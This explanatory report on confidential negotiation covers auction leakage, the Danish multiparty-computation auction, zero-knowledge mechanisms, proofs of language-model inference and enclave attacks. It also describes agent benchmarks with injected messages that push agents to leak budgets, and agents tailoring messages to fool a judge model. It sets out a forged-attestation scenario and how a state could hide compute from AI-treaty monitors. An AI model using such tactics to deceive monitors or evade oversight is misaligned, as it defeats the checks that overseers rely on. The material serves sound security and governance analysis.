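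The NDAI theorem avoids the problem because it assumes that everyone knows the outside option α₀ and that a sale is always worthwhile. An agent in an enclave can inspect an invention but can't verify what the inventor could earn elsewhere. Suppose the true α₀ is 0.5 and the inventor convinces the investor's agent that it is 0.9. The inventor's share rises from 0.75 to 0.95, and an invention worth 0.8 sells for 0.76 instead of 0.6.

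### Measuring what an outcome reveals

Cryptographers have long known that the result of a secure computation can expose its inputs. They call this "acceptable leakage" and have mostly ignored it, according to *Two and Three-Party Digital Goods Auctions* (Ah-Fat and Huth, 2020). Ah-Fat and Huth measured the leakage in auctions where the seller has unlimited copies of a product, such as software. The buyers submit secret bids, and the computation announces the single price that brings in the most money.

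With two buyers who bid $5 and $8, the seller can earn $10 by charging both of them $5, or $8 by charging one of them $8, so the price is $5. The best price always equals one of the bids. An observer who wants to know a particular buyer's bid should therefore guess the announced price. If bids are whole numbers from 1 to m, all equally likely, this guess is right with probability

(m + 1)/(2m).

When m = 9, this is 56%, compared with 11% before the announcement. As the range of bids grows, the probability approaches one half for two buyers and one third for three. Ah-Fat and Huth conjecture that it approaches 1/n for n buyers. They note that their results also apply to secure hardware, because the results depend only on the announced price.

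The buyers learn more than an outsider because each knows one of the bids. The buyer who bid $8 can tell from the $5 price that the other bid was $5. The buyer who bid $5 learns only that the other bid was either at most $2 or at least $5. Two parties in a sealed negotiation are in much the same position as these buyers, because there are no other participants whose inputs could obscure theirs.

A participant can also choose an input for what it will reveal. In an example from Ah-Fat and Huth (2018), in *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations*, three parties hold secret whole numbers x, y and z from 1 to 30 and jointly compute

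x(2y + z) + 2z.

If the first party enters x = 2, the result is 4y + 4z, which reveals only the sum of the other two numbers. If it enters x = 15, the result is 30y + 17z, and each possible result comes from only one pair of numbers. A result of 479, for instance, must come from y = 12 and z = 7. The first party can therefore learn both secrets by lying about its own number, even though the computation works exactly as designed.

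An investor can choose its budget similarly. With θ = 0.75 and a budget of 0.6, the outcome reveals about 0.72 bits on average across successes and failures. A budget of 0.375 makes success and failure equally likely, so the outcome reveals one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer.

Ah-Fat and Huth propose adding a random number to the result. They prove that this never increases the leakage about the secret inputs, but it makes the result less accurate. They accept that adding noise would hardly be tolerable in a vote, although it might suit a statistical survey. In a negotiation, a random change to the price would move money from one side to the other, and a large change could make the losing side regret the deal.

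### Learning no more than the outcome requires

Some leakage comes from the bargaining process and is avoidable. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) studies auctioneers and other organisers who learn people's private information by asking questions. It calls a procedure contextually private if the organiser can tell apart two possible answers from one person only when the difference would change the outcome, with everyone else's information held fixed.

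In a 2022 complaint against Google, Texas and other US states alleged that the company had used advertisers' losing bids to set personalised minimum prices for them in later auctions. If the allegation is true, Google harmed the advertisers by using information it hadn't needed for the original auctions.

Google was running second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Haupt and Hitzig prove that with three or more bidders, no such auction can be contextually private if the auctioneer questions one bidder at a time. Suppose Ann has bid 10, while Bob and Carl have each bid either 4 or 7. Ann pays the higher of their bids. If the auctioneer asks Bob first and Carl turns out to have bid 7, the price is 7 whatever Bob bid, so the auctioneer didn't need Bob's answer. Asking Carl first creates the same problem.

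The difficulty disappears if the auctioneer can count bidders without identifying them. The auctioneer raises the price step by step and asks only how many people would pay more. When only one person remains, the auctioneer invites them to come forward. This works as long as the two highest bids differ. Haupt and Hitzig obtain a similar result for a market in which many buyers and sellers trade at a single price. They suggest that simple tools, such as anonymous bids in tamper-evident envelopes, may be enough where advanced cryptography would be slow or hard to explain.

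A working enclave provides contextual privacy almost automatically, since no person learns anything except the result. But contextual privacy doesn't limit what the result reveals. Haupt and Hitzig give the example of an auction in which every combination of bids leads to a different payment. The auction is contextually private because every detail of the bids affects the outcome, yet anyone who knows the rule can work out all the bids from the payment. The NDAI price has the same property, since every value of ω leads to a different price.

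### Language models that leak their limits

Language models can also reveal a reserve price in words, as Liu's simulated consumer agents sometimes did. Recent tests are better at detecting such leaks than at estimating the losses they cause.

*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) contains 124 tasks in which agents for different owners must cooperate, including bargaining tasks with secret budgets. Each task has a normal version and four versions that include an attack, such as a message that pushes an agent to reveal protected information. The researchers score task completion separately from harm, because agents can close a valid deal and still leak a budget ceiling. A judge model decides whether an attack succeeded by examining evidence from the run, including the agents' messages and tool use.

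*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) estimates the harm from explicit disclosures by pairing each agent with a scripted opponent that exploits what the agent discloses. Like Liu's, this opponent is harsher than current language models, so the estimated harm per disclosure is a worst case. But the benchmark doesn't score what an agent reveals through its concessions, so the paper calls its estimate of total harm a lower bound.

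Another way to measure the value of a leak is to tell one side the secret and see how the bargain changes. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses this design. In some trials both agents know each other's reserve price, in others only one knows the other's, and in the rest each knows only a range.

If today's models make poor use of a leaked limit, the damage may come later, when the owner or a more capable model reads the transcript. Deleting the transcript helps against this, but not against an opponent that uses the leak before the session ends, because by then the leak has already affected the price.

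### What remains to check

An auditor needs some of the same information that a competitor would want. The table shows this overlap for the invention worth 0.8, which sold for 0.6.

| What the parties publish | What a competitor who knows θ learns | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The exact price, 0.6 | ω is 0.8 | Whether the price broke a legal cap or differs from the company's accounts |
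| A price range, 0.5 to 0.7 | ω is between 0.67 and 0.93 | Whether the price broke a cap, unless the cap lies inside the range |
| Only the fact of a deal | The two sides found acceptable terms | Whether the two sides reached a deal |
| A cryptographic commitment to the contract | The same, until someone opens the commitment | Later, whether a document is the original contract |

The parties can also use the calculation that exposes ω to a competitor to test their own agents. An investor that has bought the invention can estimate its value and compare it with the price. If it paid 0.66 for an invention worth 0.8, the inventor received a share of 0.825 instead of 0.75, and the investor's agent probably overpaid.

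A failed negotiation leaves no price to compare. A regulator who suspects that a lender's agent rejects one group of applicants too often can't tell from a single refusal whether it was justified.

The regulator could learn more from totals. An enclave could publish how many sessions failed for each group without identifying the applicants, much as Haupt and Hitzig's auctioneer counts bidders without naming them. If 90 of 100 sessions failed for one group and 40 of 100 for another, the regulator would have a reason to investigate. But totals hide individual results only when a group has many applicants. If a group had one applicant in a given month, the count would reveal that person's result.

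## Bargaining under cryptography instead of hardware: the Danish sugar-beet auction and hidden mechanisms

Cryptography can also compute totals from secret inputs without an enclave. In January 2008, three laptops calculated a price for Danish farmers' sugar-beet contracts from bids that none of the laptops' operators could read. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues built the system and describe it in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (2009) as the first large-scale practical use of secure multi-party computation.

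### Why the auctioneer could not see the bids

Danisco was Denmark's only sugar-beet processor. Farmers held contracts that entitled and obliged them to deliver a certain amount of beets to Danisco. They could sell these contracts to one another, but sales were rare and mostly negotiated one-to-one. When the EU drastically cut its support for beet production, the contracts needed to move to the farms where growing beets was most profitable.

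A nationwide auction could do this, but someone had to collect the bids. Danisco could have learned something about a farm's productivity and finances from its bid, and used that information when it renegotiated the farmers' contracts. The organisers could not leave Danisco out, because it administered the contracts and some farmers had pledged theirs to it as collateral for debts. Hiring a consultancy to collect the bids would have been expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on its security rules.

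Three organisations therefore shared the auctioneer's job: Danisco, the growers' association DKS, and SIMAP, the research project behind the system.

### From encrypted bids to one price

Each of the 1,229 bidders stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. The bidder's computer then split every quantity into three shares. To split the number 40, for example, it could pick a random number such as 7 and compute 40 + 7x for x = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 47, 54 and 61. Any two of these points determine the line and so reveal the 40, but one point doesn't, since a first share of 47 could also come from 20 + 27x, where the hidden number is 20. The real system used remainders after division by a large prime, so that the size of a share gave no hint of the quantity. The computer encrypted the shares and sent them to a database.

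After the deadline, the auction ran as follows.

1. A representative of each organisation inserted a USB stick holding its keys and typed a password. Each laptop decrypted its own shares.
2. For a given price, each laptop added up its shares of everything the buyers wanted. If a second farmer's 30 had become 35, 40 and 45, the first laptop would add 47 and 35 to get 82, which is a share of the total, 70. The laptops did the same for the sellers.
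3. The laptops ran a joint protocol that revealed only whether demand or supply was larger at that price.
4. They found the price by bisection, moving up if demand was larger and down if supply was. With 4,000 possible prices, this took about 12 comparisons.
5. They revealed the final price and the quantity each bidder had offered to trade at that price.

The comparisons reveal nothing beyond the final price, because anyone who knows that price can infer that demand exceeded supply below it. Supply and demand might not match exactly at any price, so the real system looked for the nearest price on either side and, if the two prices differed, opened the few bids that could determine the final one.

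Bidders traded about 25,000 tons of production rights. The researchers did not time the real computation, because they thought it wrong to compute anything they had not told the participants about. They later repeated it on the same equipment with random bids. With 500 bidders it took no more than about 15 minutes, and with 3,000 no more than about 1.4 hours.

In an online survey, 78% of the farmers who answered agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important, and 3% disagreed. About 80% were happy with the confidentiality they got. Bogetoft and colleagues caution that most farmers would not know what multi-party computation is, so the answers show a wish for secrecy rather than support for a particular technique. The survey reached farmers only after they had bid, so it missed anyone who stayed away out of distrust.

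### What colluders could do and what an authority could check

Any two of the three organisations could have privately combined their keys and decrypted the whole database of bids, and the protocol would have shown no sign of it. If all three had colluded, they could also have announced any price they liked. The main safeguard was that the organisations had different interests. DKS, for instance, represented the growers, and Danisco might have used the information against them.

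The system also relied on all three organisations running the agreed program. Its method for multiplying hidden numbers needs a contribution from every laptop, so there is no extra contribution that could reveal a wrong one. In principle, a single dishonest organisation could therefore have distorted the result. Bogetoft and colleagues accepted this because none of the three seriously suspected the others of active sabotage. Each wanted to "choose not to know" the bids, and so avoid responsibility for guarding them.

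The system produced no proof that the price was right, but a competition authority could have checked it afterwards with fairly little information. Demand falls and supply rises as the price goes up, so they normally balance at only one price. The authority could have asked all 1,229 bidders how much they had offered to buy or sell at the announced price, then compared total demand with total supply. Bidders would not have had to reveal their offers at other prices, but the check would have depended on honest answers.

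A cartel would have been harder to find. If a group of sellers had agreed to hold back contracts, the evidence would probably have been in the pattern of their full bids. The encrypted database could have served as a sealed transcript if the organisers had kept it and the keys. Because two of the organisations were enough to open it, two could have colluded to read the bids, but two could also have opened it at the authority's request, even if the third was under suspicion and refused.

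### From an auction to a negotiation

In *Efficient and confidential reallocation of contracts*, Bogetoft and Nielsen list negotiations among the technique's other possible uses. But the Danish protocol keeps inputs secret only from a minority of the computers, and in a two-party negotiation each party's computer is half of the total. The inventor and the investor would therefore have to bring in a third organisation or use a more demanding protocol.

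The auction also needed only addition, multiplication and comparison of whole numbers. Farmers could judge what a ton of production rights was worth without seeing each other's bids, whereas the investor has to examine the metal. When the secret is just a number, the parties can avoid disclosing it, so much less needs to be conditionally deleted. Only an encrypted copy remains, which any two key holders working together can read until someone destroys it or the keys.

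Bogetoft and colleagues also considered secure hardware and rejected it. Even if nobody could break into the machine, it would hold all the bids in readable form, and someone would have to install, update and back it up. Organisations with conflicting interests would then be arguing about security procedures again. Attestation partly resolves this by letting each side check which program is running, but someone still has physical control of the machine. Bogetoft and colleagues preferred that each organisation use secure hardware to protect its own computer, much as Stephenson and colleagues would split a secret among several providers' enclaves.

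### Rules that nobody else sees

The Danish farmers knew the auction's rules and hid their bids. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, study the reverse problem, in which a seller hides the rules. An earlier version was titled *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*.

A seller may want to do this because buyers can sometimes infer secrets from the rules. Suppose a seller believes that a buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the item costs the seller c, the most profitable price is (100 + c)/2. A buyer who understands this and sees a price of 70 can work out that the cost is 40.

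The traditional solution is a trusted mediator, who knows the price and reveals it only if the buyer's offer is high enough. Goethe tried this when he sold a work to his publisher. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer, who leaked it, and the publisher could then offer exactly that amount. Canetti and colleagues replace the mediator with cryptography.

1. The seller publishes a commitment to the rules and a zero-knowledge proof that they have certain properties. One such property is incentive compatibility, which means that buyers can't gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. Another is that nobody loses by taking part.
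2. The buyer checks the proof and states a value.
3. The seller announces the outcome, along with a proof that the committed rules produce this outcome for this value.
4. The buyer checks the second proof. If it fails, the buyer knows that the seller has broken the commitment.

The paper proves that this works for any rules a computer can run. The buyer learns practically nothing beyond what a perfectly discreet mediator would have revealed. The guarantee assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, as does much of internet security.

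### A hidden reserve price in small numbers

In the paper's simplest example, a seller has one item and a secret minimum price. Suppose prices run from 0 to 7 and the seller chooses 5, which is 101 in binary. Two public numbers, here 2 and 3, are drawn at random, and all results are remainders after division by 23.

For each binary digit, the seller picks a secret exponent and publishes 2 raised to that exponent if the digit is 0, or 3 raised to it if the digit is 1.

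| Digit of the price | Secret exponent | Calculation | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3² = 9 | 9 |
| 0 | 5 | 2⁵ = 32 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 3⁴ = 81 | 12 |

The first two published numbers are both 9 although the digits differ, so the buyer can't tell which digit a 9 stands for. With numbers this small, the seller could cheat by later presenting the first 9 as 2⁵. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, for which nobody knows a practical way to find both exponents, so the seller can't change the original price.

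If the buyer states a value of 6, the sale goes ahead at 5. The seller reveals the price and the exponents, and the buyer recalculates the three published numbers.

If the buyer states a value of 4, there is no sale, and the seller has to prove that the price is at least 5 without revealing it. A three-digit binary number is at least 5 if its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. To prove that the first digit is 1, the seller shows they know which power of 3 gives the first published number.

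1. The seller picks a random number, say 7, and sends 3⁷, which leaves a remainder of 2.
2. The buyer replies with a random challenge, say 4.
3. The seller computes 7 + 4 × 2 = 15, where the final 2 is the secret exponent. Powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps here, so the seller subtracts 11 and sends 4.
4. The buyer checks that 3⁴ equals 2 × 9⁴. Both leave a remainder of 12.

The random 7 hides the exponent. A seller who didn't know the exponent could prepare an answer to only one challenge, and in a real system the chance of guessing the right one is negligible.

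For the other two digits, the seller must prove that at least one is 1 without showing which. The seller runs the same procedure for both digits at once and chooses both challenges, which must add up to a number the buyer picks. This lets the seller fake one of the two proofs but not both, and the buyer can't tell which one is real. All of this takes so little computation that Canetti and colleagues think a smartwatch could do it.

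The seller in this example doesn't need to prove incentive compatibility, because a buyer facing a fixed hidden price can't gain by lying. Other rules do need a proof. Suppose a seller charges a price A for a 50% chance of getting the item and a further price B for the remaining 50%. The buyer gets nothing if half their stated value is below A, and gets the item for certain if that half is at least A and at least B. With A = 40 and B = 20, an honest buyer with a value of 70 gets nothing, because 35 is less than 40. If the same buyer claims a value of 80, they get the item for 60 and gain 10. A buyer can't gain from such a lie if A is at most B, so the seller only has to prove this inequality between two hidden numbers. The proof compares their binary digits much as before.

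A sale at the hidden reserve price reveals that price, but the seller can avoid this by making the payment random. If the reserve is 5, the buyer could pay 8 with probability 5/8 and nothing otherwise. The two sides draw the random number together so neither can rig it, and the buyer sees only whether to pay. The buyer still pays 5 on average but has to accept a gamble.

### A contract with hidden terms

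The same method works for contracts. In one of the paper's examples, an employer promises a worker a fixed share of revenue after costs, but hides both the share and the costs. The employer proves in advance that the pay will make the work worthwhile, and proves later that the wage follows from the contract. A worker who receives 15 when revenue is 100 can't tell whether this is 25% after costs of 40 or 30% after costs of 50. Canetti and colleagues suggest that employers could use this secrecy to stop workers from comparing terms, so it need not benefit both sides.

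Both parties to a negotiated contract know its terms and want to hide them only from outsiders. Suppose two companies' agents agree on a price of 5 million, and a regulator has set a cap of 6 million.

1. The companies write the price in binary, publish the commitment 9, 9, 12 and sign it.
2. The only possible price above the cap is 7, which is 111 in binary. The companies therefore prove that at least one of the three digits is 0, without showing which.
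3. The regulator checks the proof and learns that the price is at most 6.
4. If a court later orders the companies to disclose the price, they reveal the exponents, and the court checks them against the commitment.

The regulator should request a proof only for the legal cap. If it requested proofs for one cap after another, it could find the price by bisection, just as a buyer could find a seller's minimum.

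Commitments could also help with refusals, which a regulator otherwise can't assess one at a time. A lender could commit to a minimum credit score and prove after each rejection that the applicant's score was below it. The proof is the same as for a hidden reserve price. It would show that the lender applied one threshold to everyone, but not that the threshold was fair or that the scores were accurate.

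These commitments also keep the price secret against unlimited computing power, because each published number could stand for either digit. A large quantum computer would, however, let the companies find both exponents and claim a different price, so old commitments would lose their value as evidence.

The main weakness is that the companies might commit to a false contract and honour a different one. The law could discourage this by making any contract that doesn't match its published commitment unenforceable. Relying on a secret side deal would then be risky for either company, though they could still settle one in cash.

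### What a formula can't capture

Canetti and colleagues write that a firm could prove to regulators that its rules obey any relevant law, provided someone can state the requirement precisely. They concede that regulators may have to inspect the rules directly when stating the requirement is too hard or too costly, or when they care more about the spirit of the law than its letter.

A price cap is easy to write as a formula, but it is hard to write "the agents did not collude" as one, especially if they bargained in ordinary language, where a threat or an offer to share customers can take countless forms. The reserve-price proof works because the rules fix what each message means. Two language models can write anything to each other, so no formula separates honest conversations from dishonest ones.

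A proof can still cover the model's own calculations, so an auditor could at least confirm that the agreed model wrote each message.

### The cost of proving a model's replies

Until recently this was far too slow. *DiFR* reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and estimates that a reply of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days if every token needed a separate proof. Newer systems prove a whole reply at once, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, and this saves most of that time. Even so, in *zkComposer*'s (2026) measurements, another system, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as it took to generate them.

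Two systems from November 2026, Sable (Solberg, 2026) and Anthropic's FlashProve, are much faster. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as to compute them.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | Server with 192 processor cores | 0.4 |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 graphics processor | 2.6 |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor | 44 |
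| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | One H100 graphics processor | 111 |

At Sable's speed, proving a negotiation of 4,096 tokens would take about a minute and a half and cost 6.4 cents, which is trivial next to the value of most commercial contracts. Cost is no longer the main obstacle for medium-sized open models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a governance review from September, still described the overhead as orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability, and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs.

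The systems in the table prove different things, which matters in a negotiation. FlashProve's proofs hide the model's weights, so a company could use a private model. By default, however, each proof checks only one token, and according to Solberg, a truncated reply still passes as a complete one. If an agent's reply of "We accept, subject to board approval" were cut to "We accept", the other party would not see the condition.

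Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them could expose a private model's weights. An auditor also needs the prompt and the reply to check a proof, so they would see the agent's instructions, including any secret price limit. Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time, so the parties would have to bargain with that version from the start.

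Some checks are faster but give a weaker guarantee. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all of the intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens only those along a path through the network. zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same model.

A valid proof, like an attestation, doesn't show that a reply is true. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that a model's computation can be carried out correctly and still produce a confident falsehood.

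Without a formula, a regulator could name a second model as a judge. The companies would commit to the transcript and prove that the judge had read it and answered "no collusion". This statement is precise enough to prove, but the proof would have to hide the transcript as well as the model's calculations, which Sable's proof does not do. The companies could also tailor their agents' messages to satisfy the judge, as they could with a judge inside an enclave.

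## When the hardware fails or the parties are rivals

A judge inside an enclave is only as trustworthy as the chip it runs on. In autumn 2025, university researchers broke the enclave protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia with equipment that a hobbyist could afford.

### What the researchers broke

Three attacks appeared within about a month. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, while WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. All three require brief physical access to a server and control of its ordinary software, which a cloud company already has. The details below come from KU Leuven, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's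 TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Products | Equipment cost | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with older (DDR4) memory | Under €50 | Access to protected data |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Theft of a key that leads to valid attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with current (DDR5) memory | Under $1,000 | The same theft on Intel, and theft of a program's signing keys on AMD |

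Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

The stolen attestation keys do the most damage. The WireTap team used one to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs confidential contracts in enclaves, and received a secret meant only for genuine enclaves. The TEE.fail team forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical contents that passed at Intel's highest trust level. They also ran AI workloads with no protection and passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

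### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) said it would not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It said an optional memory setting on newer processors helps against Battering RAM, and advised customers to check the physical security of the machines they rely on. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on that later attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

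AMD gave the same answer in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and planned no fixes. It made an exception in December 2025, when it released updates for a different flaw that requires physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these updates as an extra precaution.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model" enclaves are supposed to address. Intel can fairly answer that it published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. For a sealed negotiation, however, Schneier's objection matters more, because the inventor and the investor chose an enclave so that they wouldn't have to trust the machine's owner, who has physical access to it.

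### Cheaper attacks and attacks by software alone

A year later, in *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) broke enclaves on current Intel and AMD servers with $159 worth of parts. On Intel TDX, which DealProof uses, they read a protected machine's memory and then restored its original state, and the machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged. They also made an attacker's machine pass as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that they showed the memory reading only in TDX's default mode. The forgery also works in the stronger optional mode, so a customer who turns that mode on could still send secrets to the attacker's machine.

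Other attacks in 2026 needed no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a team at ETH Zurich read protected memory and forged attestations on AMD servers, with a 100% success rate. The attacker must control the server's start-up software, as a cloud company does. AMD released patches for three generations of processors. In September, *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that also lets attackers forge attestations. *SKYFALL* describes a third, which extracts data from protected machines.

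Manufacturers can usually patch software flaws, and because an attestation includes the firmware version, a party can refuse to deal with an unpatched machine. But the ETH Zurich team told AMD about its attack in August 2025, and the public learned of it in April 2026. During those eight months, someone checking an attestation had no reason to refuse, and a later patch can't recover a secret that had already leaked.

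### What a forged attestation does to the parties and the auditor

Suppose a dishonest operator offers to host the talks about the heat-resistant metal.

1. The operator buys a server, attacks it in private and extracts its attestation key.
2. It sets up an ordinary, unprotected computer with a program that copies everything.
3. It signs an attestation stating that this computer is an enclave running the program the parties agreed on.
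4. The inventor and the investor check the signature and the measurement. Both are correct, so they send their secrets.
5. The talks fail. The program reports that it has deleted the session, and the operator keeps the name of the metal.
6. A year later, an auditor asks for proof of the deletion and receives the same attestation.

The forgery defeats both secrecy and auditing, because the parties and the auditor rely on the same signature. It also makes guards at a reputable data centre less useful. Chuang and colleagues could use the key they stole to sign forged attestations on any processor, so an attacker can carry out the physical attack at home.

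An attacker who isn't the host still has to get the parties to connect to the wrong computer. The encryption key inside an attestation is supposed to prevent this by linking the attestation to the connection. But SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of linking the two, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

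Neither party would notice such a breach. If a competitor later began selling parts made of the metal, the inventor would probably suspect the investor, the only other person known to have been involved. An innocent investor could not clear their name with a genuine attestation, because a forged one would look identical. The billion-dollar estimate for five providers depends on the threat of being caught. Because the chip may show no trace of the breach, that threat would have to come from cameras, guards and informants.

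A public timestamp would preserve some of the attestation's value. If the parties publish a hash of the attestation on the day of the talks, nobody can use a key stolen later to forge a different attestation for that date. The timestamp doesn't help if someone had already stolen the key by then.

### Attesting where a machine stands

Chuang and colleagues report that operators of enclave networks have begun to check where a machine is, or to accept only listed processors known to be in secure buildings. They aim to add a signature from whoever has custody of the machine. Ritual's essay compares the options available in 2026.

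- **Amazon.** Its Nitro enclaves come with an attestation signed by Amazon, which is simple to check. But Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it offers no protection from an Amazon insider with physical access.
- **Microsoft.** Azure provides a signature showing that the machine is in Microsoft's cloud. The hardware's own measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software, and outsiders can't confirm that the running copy matches the published source code.
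- **Google.** Its standard protected virtual machines had no such signature. An attestation made in somebody's basement would look the same as one from a Google data centre. Google was reportedly working on a remedy.
- **Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement.** Any hosting company could sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Intel had published the mechanism, but the tools weren't ready.
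- **Proof of Cloud.** People visit a provider and confirm that it controls a particular machine. This works without the provider's signature, but someone has to check every processor, and the planned automated versions did not yet exist.

These schemes make the forgery above much harder, because a server in the attacker's home would lack the extra signature, but they require the parties to trust the cloud company after all. That is reasonable for most business deals, since a large provider has guards and a reputation to protect, and anyone who tampers with a server there risks being seen.

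A government can get around the guards by giving the provider a secret order. The essay warns about US national security letters, which forbid the recipient to reveal them. US law restricts those letters to certain records, such as subscriber and billing details, so the US government would need another legal power to get inside an enclave. The same risk exists in any country that can compel the companies on its territory.

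Using several providers makes the result of a negotiation harder to forge but makes a leak more likely. Suppose each of three providers independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. If all three run the same negotiation and must report the same result, an attacker can forge that result only by compromising all of them, a chance of 1 in 8,000. But if each holds the secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

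Splitting the secret among the providers, as Stephenson and colleagues suggest, avoids this only while the secret is stored. One enclave must hold the whole secret while an agent inspects it, unless the language model itself runs under secure multi-party computation.

### A mediator for rival laboratories

The parties may have far more to lose than an invention. Suppose two leading AI laboratories would each prefer to slow down and spend more on safety if the other did the same. Neither wants to propose it, because a laboratory that admits it would accept a six-month pause weakens its bargaining position, and its rival keeps that information if the talks collapse.

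One proposal is to have a single language model act as mediator inside an enclave. The model reads both sides' positions and looks for an agreement, whereas an NDAI zone has an agent for each side.

1. The laboratories inspect and approve the program, including the model's instructions.
2. Each sends an encrypted statement of its true position. It might cover how far its research has got, which measures it would accept, what it wants in return and what it could never agree to.
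3. The model looks for a set of measures that everyone could accept.
4. It announces either the terms of a possible deal or that no deal is possible.
5. If there is no deal, the enclave deletes everything.

Secure multi-party computation could compare two numbers, but these positions may be hard to reduce to numbers. Laboratory A might accept a pause of up to six months with an exemption for safety research. Laboratory B might accept four months, as long as the exemption doesn't let A train larger models. A language model could suggest a four-month pause that exempts safety research on models below a certain size.

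Nobody appears to have tested the idea, and some problems would remain even with flawless hardware. The mediator's answer can reveal a secret limit, just as a price can. If the mediator always chooses the longest pause that both sides accept, and it chooses four months when A would have accepted longer, A can tell that B's limit was four months. A refusal reveals less when several laboratories take part, because nobody knows who blocked the deal.

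The laboratories also have reason to misstate their positions, and the enclave can't check whether one of them is a year away from a more powerful model. Both must trust that the mediator doesn't favour one side, as it might if one of them trained it. A neutral host is hard to find, since Google is a competitor and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in other competitors.

A breach would also expose every participant at once. Research progress and absolute limits are worth more to a rival than a price ceiling, and they stay sensitive for longer. A competition authority might want to review the talks, since companies that agree to delay products can harm customers.

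### Why rival states can't rely on the same chip

If the mediator did find a deal, each side would need to know that the other was keeping to it. Enclaves could in principle help, because a data centre's processors could attest that they run only approved AI models with approved safeguards. Inspectors would then not have to read anyone's conversations. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) examines this possibility. The post was written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views.

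The post is sympathetic to enclaves but argues that current ones are inadequate for a treaty between states. The state under inspection owns the data centre, so it has unlimited time alone with the chips, and Gloria Z thinks extracting keys is fairly easy under those conditions. An endorsement from the machine's operator is worthless here because the operator is the state being inspected.

Intel, AMD and Nvidia create or certify the keys that identify their chips, and anyone with access to those keys could produce valid attestations without owning a chip. All three companies are American, so China would have to trust that the US government had never obtained their help. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable to rely only on manufacturers based in one country.

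Outsiders also cannot verify that a chip matches its published design. In the post's opening summary, Gloria Z calls this lack of auditability the biggest problem, but in the closing assessment she names the manufacturers' keys instead. Projects such as OpenTitan help by publishing designs for security chips, but the factories and supply chains remain opaque.

Even a perfect enclave vouches only for itself. The operator could run a compliant virtual machine for the inspectors and another on the same hardware for secret work. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, that hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden part performs

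10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second,

and reaches 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. This last problem applies to monitoring and not to the mediator, which only has to run one program honestly for a few hours. The other three apply to both.

Gloria Z expects many of the weaknesses to be fixable with effort, because companies that sell private AI services also need auditable software and stronger chips. The post identifies two problems without a settled solution, the hidden computing capacity and the manufacturers' keys. Commercial demand seems less likely to solve these, since an ordinary customer isn't worried that Intel and the US government are conspiring against them.

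### Recomputation and guards instead of a shared chip

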